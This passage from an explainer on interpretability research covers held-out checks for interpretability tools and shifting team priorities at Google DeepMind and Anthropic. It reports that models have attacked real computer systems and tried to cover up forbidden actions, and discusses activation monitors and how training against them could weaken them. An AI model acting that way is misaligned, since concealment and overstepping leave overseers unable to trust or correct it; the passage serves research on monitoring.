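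Another response, which Goodfire suggests, is to keep some measures out of training altogether. This works best when the held-out measure could fail for different reasons than the one used in training. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations may share a flaw, such as the single dominant direction that Delisle and Tan found. More independent checks include performance on unseen problems and whether an edit changes only the intended concept. The grokking experiment tests performance on unseen problems, and the induction experiment uses a separate measure of attention as its check.

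A held-out measure also stops being independent if researchers use it to choose their settings. Sheppard and colleagues tuned the UFO by trial and error on the tasks they report. Testing the same settings on another arithmetic task would show how much of the UFO's benefit depends on that tuning.

### Where interpretability teams put their effort

Large companies have recently moved towards using interpretability to solve immediate problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Google DeepMind team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The Anthropic team now concentrates on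 work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with more basic research on how models think and generalize.

Lindsey gives two main reasons for the urgency. The first is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their text may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The second is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behaviour.

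Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, because written reasoning may reveal less. Relying on such monitors makes it riskier to train against internal readings, since a developer could damage the tool for detecting when training has gone wrong. Most of the work is diagnostic, but the team also wants to predict how training will affect the alignment of future models. This would help developers choose better data without putting the monitors into the loss.
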